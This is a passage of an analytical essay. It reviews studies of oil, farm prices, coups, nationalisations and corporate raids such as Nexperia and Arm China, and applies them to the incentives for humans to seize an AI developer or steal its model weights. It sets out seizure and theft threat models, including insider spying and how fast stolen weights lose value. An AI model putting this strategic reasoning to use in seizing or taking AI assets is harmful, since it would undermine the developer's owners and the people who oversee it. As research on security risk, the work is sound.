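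Blair and colleagues also tested an idea that Richard Snyder and Ravi Bhavnani put forward in 2005, that some resources are lootable, meaning that a small, poorly equipped group can easily take them, carry them off and sell them. They quote Snyder and Bhavnani's definition of lootable resources as "high-value goods with low economic barriers to entry". Whether a good is lootable also depends on where it is found. Diamonds near the surface in riverbeds are lootable because unskilled workers can collect them over areas too large to fence. Chemically identical diamonds deep underground are not, because mining them takes shafts, heavy equipment and engineers.

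Blair and colleagues combined the estimates in two ways. The first gives the most weight to the most precise estimates. The second assumes that the true effect varies between studies, so it is a better guide to places that nobody has studied. In the table, p is the probability of getting an average at least as far from zero as the one shown if the true effect were zero.

| Commodity | Estimates | Precision-weighted effect | Effect if true effects differ |
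|---|---|---|---|
| All types, counted equally | 88 | −0.001 (p = 0.62) | 0.004 (p = 0.22) |
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.17) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 (p = 0.001) | 0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Minerals from small-scale (artisanal) mining | 16 | 0.004 (p = 0.03) | 0.004 (p = 0.07) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.90) | 0.003 (p = 0.40) |
| Several types together | 10 | 0.004 (p = 0.59) | 0.006 (p = 0.73) |

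Commodity prices in general have no detectable effect on conflict, but higher farm prices reduce it, and higher prices for oil and artisanal minerals increase it. These results come from the September 2020 working paper, and the abstract of the article Blair and colleagues published in January 2021 gives the same pattern.

All of these effects are very small when measured in standard deviations. Squaring an effect gives a rough estimate of the share of the variation in conflict it explains, which is about 0.01% for oil and 0.04% for farm goods.

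A small effect of this kind can still matter a great deal locally, because prices swing widely and attacks are rare. Blair and colleagues applied two of their averages to actual price changes. The oil price rose by 116% between 1998 and 2000, which implies 16% more paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil-producing areas. The coffee price rose by 191% between 1993 and 1998, which implies 55% fewer attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia.

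The oil result is the firmest, since both methods give the same answer, but it comes mainly from comparisons of districts within countries. The four estimates that compare whole countries average 0.005, which could easily be due to chance. There is therefore clear evidence that a high oil price brings more fighting near the oil, but weaker evidence that it brings more attempts to take over the government that owns it. Blair and colleagues had planned to separate rebellions aimed at the capital from rebellions over territory, but too few of the studies made the distinction. The political scientist Paine has argued that oil leads to separatist wars but not to wars for control of the central government. If he is right, rebels try to take the oil-producing territory within their reach rather than the government that owns the oil.

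The farm result depends more on the method. Its second average is less than half the first and could be due to chance, because the studies disagree. Some crops need more capital than others, and Crost and Felter found that high banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the fruit but not where smallholders did.

The result for artisanal minerals depends heavily on one very precise study by Anouk Rigterink. When Blair and colleagues limited the weight of the most precise estimates, the average stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant.

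Commercial mines are the closest match to an AI developer, because both need engineers, expensive equipment and a way to get the product to buyers. Blair and colleagues suggest that these needs may deter rebels, so that a higher price makes no difference. They are wary of reading much into four estimates, one of which is from Berman and colleagues, who excluded small-scale and illegal mines and still found that higher prices brought more violence. Armed groups can profit from a mine without running it by taking a cut from its operators.

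### Farm prices and full-scale wars

Only one study in Blair and colleagues' collection, by Bazzi and Blattman, tested whether farm prices affect the outbreak of full civil wars, defined as those with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. It found little effect. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed the same data and traced this null result to how Bazzi and Blattman had built their price index.

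An index of this kind averages the world prices of a country's exports, giving more weight to the goods it exports most. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights every year, using export shares from two to four years earlier. But unrest often begins well before a war does. If it drives farmers off their coffee plots, coffee's share of exports falls and the index changes, even though no world price has changed. Ciccone kept each country's weights fixed, so only prices could change the index.

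With fixed weights, a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices over three years cuts the chance that a civil war starts by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30% of the usual risk. From 1980 onwards the reduction is about 40%, and in sub-Saharan Africa over the same period it is about 60%. With changing weights, the worldwide effect is about a third as large and could be due to chance.

Ciccone's finding contradicts Bazzi and Blattman on farm goods but extends the conclusion of Blair and colleagues to the deadliest wars. However, it depends on the choice of price index. When Ciccone used only the price of each country's main farm export, the worldwide effect over the full period from 1957 was no longer significant. In the same calculations, a combined index of oil, gas and mineral prices mostly had no clear effect on the outbreak of war, perhaps because it combines resources that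 have opposite effects.

This and the evidence from Colombia make the opportunity-cost effect fairly credible for farm workers. Nobody has tested it on people who earn close to what an AI developer's engineers earn.

### Onshore and offshore oil

Coffee and oil differ in many ways, so the contrast between them can't show which difference matters. Onshore and offshore oil are much more alike. Both need a lot of capital and few workers, and both enrich the government that taxes them. They differ in how exposed they are to rebels, who can tap a pipeline, occupy a well or extort money from its operator on land but can do very little to a platform at sea.

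Andersen and colleagues built their study on this difference. They start from the contest described in the previous section, in which each side puts in an effort of h·c·V, and also assume that oil income makes a side stronger. The government earns income from both onshore and offshore oil, while rebels can steal only from onshore oil. A higher oil price therefore increases the prize V wherever the oil is, but its effect on the strengths h and c depends on the oil's location.

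Suppose the government's strength is 0.80, the rebels' is 0.20 and the prize is 100, so each side's effort is 16. A rise in the oil price then increases the prize to 120. If the new income raises the government's strength to 0.86, each side's effort falls to 14.4. If it raises the government's strength only to 0.82, effort rises to 17.7, because the larger prize increases effort more than the government's added strength reduces it. If the rebels capture enough of the income to gain strength relative to the government, the larger prize and the shift in strength both lead to more fighting.

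To test the model, Andersen and colleagues followed 132 countries from 1962 to 2009. They counted an escalation when a country moved from peace to conflict (at least 25 battle deaths in a year) or from either to war (at least 1,000). Escalations occurred in about 3% of the yearly observations. They multiplied the average value of each country's onshore and offshore oil, as a share of GDP, by the change in the world oil price.

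The oil price had no significant effect on escalation when all oil was treated alike, as in the earlier studies. Separating onshore from offshore oil showed effects in opposite directions. In Iraq, a large onshore producer, a rise of one standard deviation in the oil price (about 29% in a year) increases the chance of escalation by 3 percentage points, or 28% of its usual level. In Azerbaijan, a large offshore producer, the same rise reduces the chance by 1.6 points, or 39% of its usual level. These two countries depend on oil far more than most. For an average onshore producer, the increase is 8% of the usual level, and for an average offshore producer, the reduction is 3%.

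The two effects cancel out when a country gets about 38% of its oil from onshore wells. A higher price makes escalation more likely in countries above that threshold, such as Syria, Sudan, Libya, Iraq and Chad, and less likely in those below it, such as Azerbaijan, Cameroon and Mexico. A 30% price rise also makes a large offshore producer over 50% more likely to end an ongoing conflict.

Andersen and colleagues found that rebels also become stronger when onshore oil gains value, as would be expected if looted income is the reason. The same one-standard-deviation rise in price raises the number of active rebel groups by 0.04 in a country like Iraq, which is 13% of the average across countries, and lowers it by 0.03 in a country like Azerbaijan. The onshore effect was much larger in countries where a separate dataset had documented oil looting.

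By this measure, rebels gain on the government only when more than 49% of the oil is onshore. Between 38% and 49%, a price rise seems to both strengthen the government and increase fighting, as in the example where effort rose to 17.7. That would be direct evidence of a prize effect, but the margins of error are too wide to tell 38% and 49% apart.

Andersen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two wars. In the early 1970s, oil discoveries in Aceh, in northern Indonesia, almost doubled Indonesia's production, 80% of which was onshore. The oil price then quadrupled in the 1973 crisis. A separatist movement that had demanded protection money from an oil company launched an offensive in 1976 and grew while prices were high. The government defeated it only around 1980, when prices began to fall. In Angola, new deep-water wells doubled offshore production at the end of the 1990s. The government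 borrowed against future oil income, bought weapons and in 1999 attacked the rebel movement UNITA, which it destroyed as a conventional army.

These results survive most of the checks that Andersen and colleagues ran, including one that used only production shares from 1962, before governments could have moved their drilling out to sea to escape rebels. Two other checks weaken the results. When they excluded members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, the onshore effect on escalation shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. When they controlled for religious and ethnic divisions, colonial history, geography, population and region all at once, neither effect was significant, and the offshore one shrank by about two thirds. The directions of the effects stayed the same throughout.

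### Why access to the income matters more than its size

Andersen and colleagues' main estimates cover the effect of a 29% rise in the oil price on a country that produces oil worth 20% of GDP. The chance that conflict will escalate goes up by about 1.3 percentage points if all the oil is onshore, and down by about 0.8 points if all of it is offshore. Both effects would double if the oil were worth 40% of GDP. The effect grows with the size of the income, and whether fighting increases or decreases depends on who can reach that income.

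The offshore result is the most informative one for AI developers. A government with offshore oil is just as tempting to overthrow as one with onshore oil, because whoever takes the capital gets the revenue. Yet offshore oil appears to make war less likely, so the capacity effect can outweigh the prize effect when the income goes only to the current holder.

An AI developer has assets of both kinds. Customer payments are more like offshore oil, because they go into accounts that only the company's officers control. Model weights that some employees could copy are more like a pipeline. A rise in the value of AI could therefore reduce attempts to take over the whole company while increasing attempts to steal from it.

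Access to a resource can be legal as well as physical. Fetzer and Marden found more conflict where people could contest the title to land, which Andersen and colleagues cite as a form of institutional lootability. A rival claimant can take land if the owner's title is weak, even though nobody can carry it away. Control of a company may be open to seizure in a similar way when its founders, board and trustees disagree about who has final authority.

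Less fighting does not always benefit the people the winner governs. Andersen and colleagues point out that offshore oil has kept oppressive governments secure in Congo, Angola and Equatorial Guinea. Similarly, income that protects an AI developer from seizure would protect its leaders whether they are good or bad.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The countries in these studies are poor. Those in Blair and colleagues' sample are on average about 40% as rich as the world as a whole and two thirds more prone to conflict. Their governments often cannot guard a pipeline or catch the people who drill into it. A faction that occupied a data centre in the United States would face a far stronger police force and army, so it would be less likely to succeed and more certain to suffer losses if it failed.

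A government with oil income can also spend it directly on soldiers, as Angola's did. An AI developer cannot raise an army, so it relies on its host state for protection against force. The capacity effect may therefore be weaker for a developer than for an oil state, unless the host state collects a large share of the developer's income in tax or values the developer enough to protect it anyway.

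A rebellion needs hundreds or thousands of fighters, whereas a seizure of an AI developer might need only a few well-paid directors or engineers. The evidence on opportunity cost concerns rural labourers who could join a rebellion. Rebels also have no equivalent to many of the options open to directors or engineers, such as a board vote or a lawsuit. A coup by insiders resembles a company takeover more than a guerrilla war does, but Blair and colleagues found too few studies of coups to include any.

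The price changes in these studies are modest compared with growth in AI. The oil price typically moves by about 29% in a year, whereas Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in a single quarter of 2026, and some people expect advanced AI to become worth more than any industry in history. We can't infer the effect of a hundredfold increase from an estimate based on swings of 30%. Oil prices also fall again after rising, which gives rebels a reason to strike while prices are high. Someone who expects a developer to keep gaining value has a reason to wait, unless they also expect their chance of seizing it to shrink.

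## Evidence from coups, nationalisations and seizures of companies

A coup takes far fewer people than a rebellion, and most of them already work for the government they want to take over. Nationalisations and company raids resemble the seizure of an AI developer even more closely, because the target is an organisation with staff, suppliers and customers. These events are rarer than attacks on pipelines, so there is less statistical evidence on them than on civil war. Some of the best evidence about r, the share of the prize that a seizer keeps, comes from individual cases.

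### Oil and coups

Onshore and offshore oil have opposite effects on coups, as they do on civil conflict. *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (Nordvik, 2019) found that a rise in the oil price makes coups more likely in countries whose oil is mostly onshore and less likely in countries whose oil is mostly offshore. Nordvik's 2014 working paper, which covered 172 countries from 1900 to 2012, reported the same pattern. Earlier studies had found no link between oil and coups, possibly because they didn't separate onshore from offshore oil.

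Officers who take the capital get the revenue from both onshore and offshore oil, so the reason can't be quite the same as for rebellions. Nordvik suggests that onshore oil, unlike offshore oil, leads governments to build up their armies. Wells and pipelines on land need guarding, and an army large enough to guard them can also remove the ruler. Nordvik calls this mechanism likely, but other explanations are possible. For example, a government with rebels near its oilfields might have both a large army and discontented officers whatever the price of oil.

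The timing of the income may matter too. *Oil discovery, oil production, and coups d'état* (Langø, Bell and Wolford, 2022) compared discoveries with production in a global sample of states from 1980 to 2010. In states already producing oil, the prize effect and the capacity effect offset each other. After a new discovery, everyone could see that the state was about to get richer, but the government could not yet spend the money on loyal troops or on buying off rivals. Coup attempts were unusually likely during that period, and likely to fail. This fits the commitment problem, since plotters who expect their odds to get worse may accept poor odds now.

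*Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2023), a second study of discoveries, reached a different conclusion about coup attempts. It followed 527 autocrats in 121 countries, 79 of whom were in office when at least one giant oil or gas field (more than 500 million barrels) was discovered. A discovery cut the risk of overthrow by 30% to 50%. In one model, it multiplied a leader's remaining time in office by 2.29, so a leader with five years left would last about eleven and a half. Most of the gain came from opponents waiting longer before attempting a coup, and less from coups failing more often.

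Brausmann and Grieg rely on the fact that rulers cannot choose when oil is discovered. They checked this by repeating the analysis as if each discovery had happened five years earlier, and found no effect at the false date. They also found no sign that more secure rulers attracted more drilling.

Both studies suggest that oil makes a ruler harder to overthrow, but one finds more attempts after a discovery and the other finds that attempts come later. Differences in how they measure time may explain some of this. Brausmann and Grieg count a leader as a discoverer from the year of the find until the leader leaves office, which averages the risky first years with the richer ones that follow. They also studied only autocrats, whereas Langø and colleagues included other kinds of government.

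Brausmann and Grieg also point out that oil production starts on average six to eight years after a discovery, but a ruler can borrow against the oil at once. Lenders are much less willing to finance someone who might win a coup. AI developers have the same advantage as the ruler. Anthropic's investors have paid in advance for profits it has yet to earn, so it can already spend on its own defence. The period of danger would be longer if the value arrived suddenly and no investor had yet financed it.

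Even in ordinary times, most coup attempts fail (63% in Brausmann and Grieg's data). The average potential plotter would face a higher failure rate, because people who think their chances are poor mostly never try.

### Guards who can take what they protect

A force strong enough to defend a ruler can also overthrow that ruler. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models this dilemma for a rich elite that governs a country and fears that democracy would tax it heavily. The elite can either allow democracy or build an army. If it builds an army, it can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them less and risk a coup.

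In the model, the yearly pay that keeps a soldier loyal is

d·[p·M + (1 − p)·A],

where p is the chance that a coup succeeds, M is what a soldier would earn each year if the army ruled, and A is what the same person would earn as an ordinary citizen after a failed coup. The factor d is the value the soldier puts on next year's income relative to this year's.

Suppose a country has 100 people, of whom 10 are soldiers, and p is 0.5, d is 0.9, M is 10 and A is 2. The elite must then pay each soldier 5.4 a year to stay loyal, or 54 in all. Suppose the country then finds a resource that yields 100 a year. A military government would split that among the 10 soldiers, which raises M to 20. A democracy would split it among all 100 people, which raises A to 3. The total cost of loyalty rises to 103.5 a year, so the elite must pay the soldiers about half of the new income and can keep the rest.

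A new democracy that inherits the same army is in a much worse position. The soldiers expect it to shrink the army as soon as it can, so they don't believe any promise of future pay. The democracy would have to compensate them immediately for everything they give up by staying loyal. This comes to d/(1 − d)·p·(M − A) per soldier.

| | Yearly cost of loyalty if soldiers trust the holder to keep paying | Cost of loyalty, due at once, if they do not |
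|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 54 | 360 |
| After a discovery worth 100 a year | 103.5 | 765 |

The discovery brings in 100 in its first year but adds 405 to what the democracy must pay immediately. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore conclude that natural resources make new democracies more likely to fall to coups. They find that the effect for a ruling elite can go either way, because a richer elite has more reason to keep an army and the army has more reason to turn on it. Army size also matters, because each soldier gets a smaller share of the loot in a larger army.

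Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to a country with a foreign enemy. In this version, coups against a new democracy become less likely, because a government that needs its soldiers has a reason to keep paying them, and the soldiers know it.

The closest thing an AI developer has to an army is the people who guard its model weights and run its systems. Those who hold shares are close to the first column of the table, because their reward lasts and grows with the company. A security contractor who is paid a fixed fee and expects to be replaced by software next year is closer to the second column. A rise in the developer's value would make the contractor's loyalty much more expensive to buy.

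The historical support for the model is mostly illustrative. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and has remained a democracy, with Guatemala and El Salvador, where elites built armies to repress the poor and those armies eventually took power. The three countries differed in many other ways.

### Setting armed forces against each other

Rulers who distrust their army often create a second force outside its chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a secret police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested its effects using data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where such a force existed, but they were no less common. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

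The case studies help to explain why coups failed. A counterweight could work by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, or by giving some armed people a reason to resist. De Bruin found much more evidence of resistance than of difficulty coordinating. Members of a presidential guard fight for the current ruler because a new one would probably disband the guard.

The increase in coup attempts could have two causes. The army may resent a rival force and strike before it grows strong. But rulers who already sense a plot are also more likely to create a new force, so the plot may have come first. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that De Bruin's 2020 book acknowledges that the data cannot settle which explanation is right. In the book's findings, new militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while presidential guards and militarised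 police had no significant effect. A coup attempt was more likely to grow into a civil war where an armed counterweight existed.

Other researchers have reached different results. According to *Coup proofing latent concept and measurement*, Jonathan Powell (not the Powell of the bargaining models) found in 2012 that paramilitary forces made coups less likely to be attempted and less likely to succeed. Böhmelt and Pilster found a turning point at two equally strong military organisations, beyond which further division made coups more likely. A coup researcher who reviewed De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) was unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Scholars agree more about how counterbalancing affects whether coups succeed than about how it affects whether they are attempted.

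Anthropic divides authority among its founders, a trust and its employees. If De Bruin's results applied here, that division would make an internal seizure less likely to succeed but no less likely to be attempted. The risk would be highest soon after a new body gained power. The analogy is loose, because none of these groups is armed and a court can settle their disputes.

### When governments take over oil companies

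A host state that nationalises a company usually faces little armed resistance, so it is likely to succeed and its decision depends mostly on what it would gain. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments nationalised more often when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. Both results held in comparisons of each country with its own past.

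They also built a model to explain why governments nationalise even when a private company would run the oilfields better. Suppose a foreign company earns 100 a year and pays 60 of it to the state. If the state takes over, it gets the whole 100 this year, but profits then fall to 50 a year because it runs the fields worse. It gains 40 now but loses 10 in each later year, or 100 over ten more years, so it leaves the company alone.

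Seizure becomes worthwhile if a price spike triples this year's profit and then disappears, because the state would gain 120 at once and still lose only 100 later. If the price tripled permanently, the immediate gain would still be 120, but the later losses would rise to 300, and seizure would again not be worthwhile. A temporary boom therefore creates a stronger incentive to seize than a lasting one, which matters for AI because many people expect its value to keep growing.

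In the long run, the state gains from nationalising a company only if it can earn more profit alone than it already collects. If it collects 60% of the profit, it must be able to earn more than 60% of the current profit alone. The United States collects 21% of company profits in federal tax, so by this calculation it could gain from taking over a developer even if most of the profit disappeared. The calculation leaves out compensation to the owners and the loss of investors whom a seizure would scare away from other American companies. Both would raise the threshold considerably.

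Weak institutions make seizure less risky for a leader. Where courts are independent and voters can punish the government, an illegal seizure may fail or end the leader's career. In *Why Do Leaders Nationalize the Oil Industry?*, Mahdavi (2014) likewise found that leaders nationalised when prices were high and few institutions constrained them. Nationalisations also came in waves. Mahdavi argues that this is because foreign companies and their home governments find it harder to retaliate once several countries have nationalised.

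Iran's experience shows how retaliation can affect r. After Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, British pressure kept most buyers and tankers away, and production fell by more than 90%. Iraq, Libya, Kuwait and Venezuela took over foreign oil operations in the 1970s, when oil was scarce, and found plenty of buyers. The oil's value to the seizer depended on whether others would trade with the new owner.

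In later work, Mahdavi argues that leaders nationalise to stay in power, because they get the extra revenue soon, while the damage to the industry appears years later. A leader who might lose office next year could therefore rationally seize an industry even if doing so makes the country poorer. Studies of oil cannot show how strong this motive would be for nationalising AI, because an oil well can keep pumping for a time after its engineers leave, whereas an AI developer might decline sooner.

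### Corporate raiders and the price of control

In Russia, private rivals have used officials and courts to seize companies. Russians call this *reiderstvo*, from the English word "raider". Raiders have relied on forged documents, corrupt rulings and criminal charges against owners, and the practice has little to do with buying shares on a stock exchange.

Rochlitz (2014), in *Corporate Raiding and the Role of the State in Russia*, collected 312 cases of corporate raiding from 1999 to 2010 and compared them across regions. Raids were more common where the winning party had done better in national elections, controlling for press freedom, local democracy and the governor's ties to the region. One interpretation he offers is that the central government tolerated predatory officials as long as they delivered votes.

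This suggests that a raider's chance of success depended heavily on whether the state would punish the raid. Profitable companies were attractive targets throughout Russia, but raiding them was safer in some regions than in others. However, the data include only raids that became known, and quiet raids may follow a different pattern. Rochlitz's comparison also cannot prove that elections caused the state to tolerate raids, because powerful local networks might have produced both the votes and the raids.

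Raiders often wanted a company's land or buildings, which keep their value when the staff leave. A raid on a business that depends on its employees would usually have a much lower r.

Control of a company can be worth more than a share of its profits, even when it changes hands legally. Private benefits of control are gains that go only to whoever controls the company and not to its other owners, such as contracts for a relative's firm or the power to choose the company's direction. *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004) measured these gains using 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries.

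Their method compares the price a buyer pays for a controlling block of shares with the price on the stock exchange afterwards. Suppose a buyer pays $14 a share for a controlling 30% of a company, and the shares then trade at $10. Shares bought at either price carry the same right to future profits, so the extra $4 must be for control. The buyer paid 40% above the market price on 30% of the shares, which equals 12% of the whole company's market value.

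On average, control was worth 14% of a company's equity. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil, with the United States at about 1%. The private benefits of control were smaller where the law protected small shareholders, but also where more people read newspapers, tax compliance was higher and companies faced more competition. In the analysis that included all these factors, newspaper readership and tax compliance seemed to matter most.

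These figures are a rough guide to r for someone who gains control of a company without owning it. The profits still belong to the shareholders, so the new controller keeps only the private benefits. For Anthropic, worth roughly $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, the American average of 1% would be $13 billion, already a great deal for a few individuals to share, and the worldwide average of 14% would be $182 billion.

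But the measure probably misses much of what makes control of an AI developer attractive. The companies in the sample could not give their controllers military or political power. The price difference also reflects only the benefits the seller managed to charge for, so a buyer who bargained well may have gained more than that difference.

### Venezuela's oil company after the strike

Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA) had belonged to the state since 1976, but its managers ran it largely independently. President Hugo Chávez wanted to control its money and policy. In December 2002, managers and many workers joined a national strike meant to force him from office. Production fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. The strike collapsed by February 2003, and the government dismissed about 18,000 people, between two fifths and half of the company's workforce.

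The government restarted the fields with loyal staff, retired workers, soldiers and contractors. The US government estimated production at roughly 2.6 million barrels a day in 2004, about 85% of the company's previous output, though Venezuela claimed more. Revenue held up far better than output because the oil price more than tripled between 2003 and 2008. Chávez could also direct the money as he liked, and PDVSA paid for large social programmes outside the ordinary budget.

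The losses grew with time. PDVSA never returned to its earlier output, and by 2020 Venezuela was producing around half a million barrels a day. Some of the dismissed managers went to Colombia and built up Pacific Rubiales, which became one of the country's largest oil producers.

Nobody can say how much of the decline came from the dismissals, because the government also invested too little in the wells, the oil price fell after 2014, and the United States later imposed sanctions. But the case shows that r can look high for several years in an industry whose equipment keeps working without the people who planned it, and a leader who needs money soon may care only about those years.

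### The Arm China chief who stayed

Arm, a British company, designs the processors in most of the world's phones and sold its designs in China through Arm China, a joint venture in which Chinese investors held 51% and Arm held the rest. In June 2020 the board voted seven to one to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, accusing him of conflicts of interest. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed. He was still the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which makes documents binding in China, so the board's vote had no practical effect.

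Wu ran the company for nearly two more years. In April 2022 the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, and the owners regained control.

During that time Wu kept the staff, the offices and the power to hire and set strategy, and customers continued to pay for designs. Arm could have stopped supplying the designs, but China brought in about a fifth of its revenue, so cutting Wu off would have been expensive for Arm too. Wu had most of an owner's authority but only part of the financial value, because he could not sell the owners' shares and the business still depended on technology that Arm developed in Britain.

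The outcome of the contest depended on the local registration office, which none of the shareholders controlled. This supports the idea that formal votes count only as far as the host state enforces them. The case is weak evidence of how often a dismissed chief executive could do the same elsewhere, because company seals have much less legal force in the United States and the case became famous for being so unusual.

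### Nexperia, a company in two halves

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. In late September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law on the supply of goods to restrict Wingtech's control. The order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

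A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all the votes on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. Nexperia's *Sustainability Report 2025* adds that the court also appointed a director with a decisive vote. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* reports that, in a later ruling, the court saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions and had restricted the powers of European managers. The Dutch government's stated reasons were national security and the supply of chips. A rise in Nexperia's value does not appear to have been the trigger, so the case is more informative about r than about the prize effect.

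The seizure reached only part of the company. China temporarily blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to halt production of some cars. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025 as a goodwill gesture, but the court's measures stayed in force. By then the Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, which had interrupted their supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut.

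Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese sides needed each other, because the Dutch side had the wafer factories in Hamburg and Manchester and the Chinese side had the plant in Dongguan that assembled and tested about 70% of the company's shipments. Both have since tried to replace what they lost. The Chinese arm began mass production on larger, locally made wafers less than 11 months after the wafer cutoff, its top executive told Zhang (2026) in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

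Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its books from October 2025 and recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for that year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The losses were nearly three times its operating income before they were deducted, which was about $414 million. Revenue was almost unchanged at $2.04 billion, but the first nine months came before the split, so revenue for the year is weak evidence of how much business the Dutch side can keep.

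Wingtech also did badly. The Standard's *Nexperia says it is not trying to harm Wingtech shareholders* (2026) reported that Wingtech recorded a loss of 8.95 billion yuan on Nexperia and now values it at 24.38 billion. If the whole loss came from the revaluation, losing control reduced Nexperia's value in Wingtech's accounts by about 27%. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026 and attributes this to the dispute. But Nexperia's normal sales account for only a little over a third of that fall, and Wingtech had also been selling its electronics-assembly business.

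Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia, and the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, or face fines of up to €300 million. The court also allowed the officials it had appointed to look for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech or are currently trying to divide Nexperia. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China.

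The damage done by the seizure cannot be separated from the damage done by China's export ban and the wider trade conflict. Nexperia might have stayed whole if it had had a different owner or if China had retaliated less. But when it split, each side kept roughly the factories that its own courts and police could reach. So an AI developer with its staff and data centres in one country would be easier for that country's government to seize intact. The developer would still need new chips from Taiwan, where the seizing government's orders would not apply.

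## What a seizer of AI systems and compute would get

A seized AI developer could split up as Nexperia did, because its weights are easy to copy, its chips stay where they are, and its staff can leave. V and r therefore differ by asset, and different factions would want different assets.

### Why a stolen model loses value

A faction that mainly wants to use a model can steal a copy of its weights instead of taking over the developer. The thief doesn't have to defeat the board, keep the staff or pay rent on data centres, and the developer may not notice the theft for some time. Insider spying has already happened. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* (2026) that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug.

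A stolen model loses value because other companies soon offer the same abilities at a lower price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test correctly, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline in price slows from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter after two years.

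Suppose a thief copies a new model and sells its work. A job that sells for $100 on the day of the theft costs the thief $20 in chips and power. The table shows the job's market price at each rate of decline.

| Months since the theft | Price falls 32% a quarter | Price falls 47% a quarter | Price falls 66% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $68 | $53 | $34 |
| 6 | $46 | $28 | $12 |
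| 9 | $31 | $15 | $4 |
| 12 | $21 | $8 | $1 |

At the middle rate, a thief who sells one job at the start of each quarter earns $80, then $33, then $8, and after that would lose money. The total is $121, or about four and a half months of profit at the original price. The copy is worth about six months of the original profit at the slow rate and about three and a half months at the fast rate. The example holds the thief's costs at $20, so a thief who could get better chips could keep making a profit for longer.

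The true rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other researchers' estimates, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Prices matter less to a faction that doesn't plan to sell anything. A government that wants a model to find flaws in an enemy's software cares whether the enemy has an equally good model, so a stolen copy loses its advantage when comparable models become available to everyone. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely downloadable models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. A thief who took a model already on sale could expect to be ahead of the public for about that long.

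An unreleased model would give a longer lead. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

If a faction can get most of what it wants from a stolen copy of a model, a takeover becomes less attractive. The option of stealing has the same effect as a larger S in the formula for when an attempt is worthwhile. But fast ageing of models makes a takeover more attractive, because a faction that wants to stay ahead for years would have to either steal repeatedly or control the organisation that makes the new models.

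### Chips and data centres

Unlike a file, a data centre can't be carried off, and it stops working without electricity, cooling and repairs. A single developer's compute may also be spread across several sites. In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude was running on a million Amazon chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*). Someone who occupied one site would have only part of the system, but could still do a lot of damage. Anthropic has warned investors that its other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one (Newsbeast, *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). A seizer may therefore gain more from using a data centre as a threat than from earning income with it.

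Individual chips are easier to steal, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. But training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working together, so a stolen crate is worth roughly what the chips would resell for.

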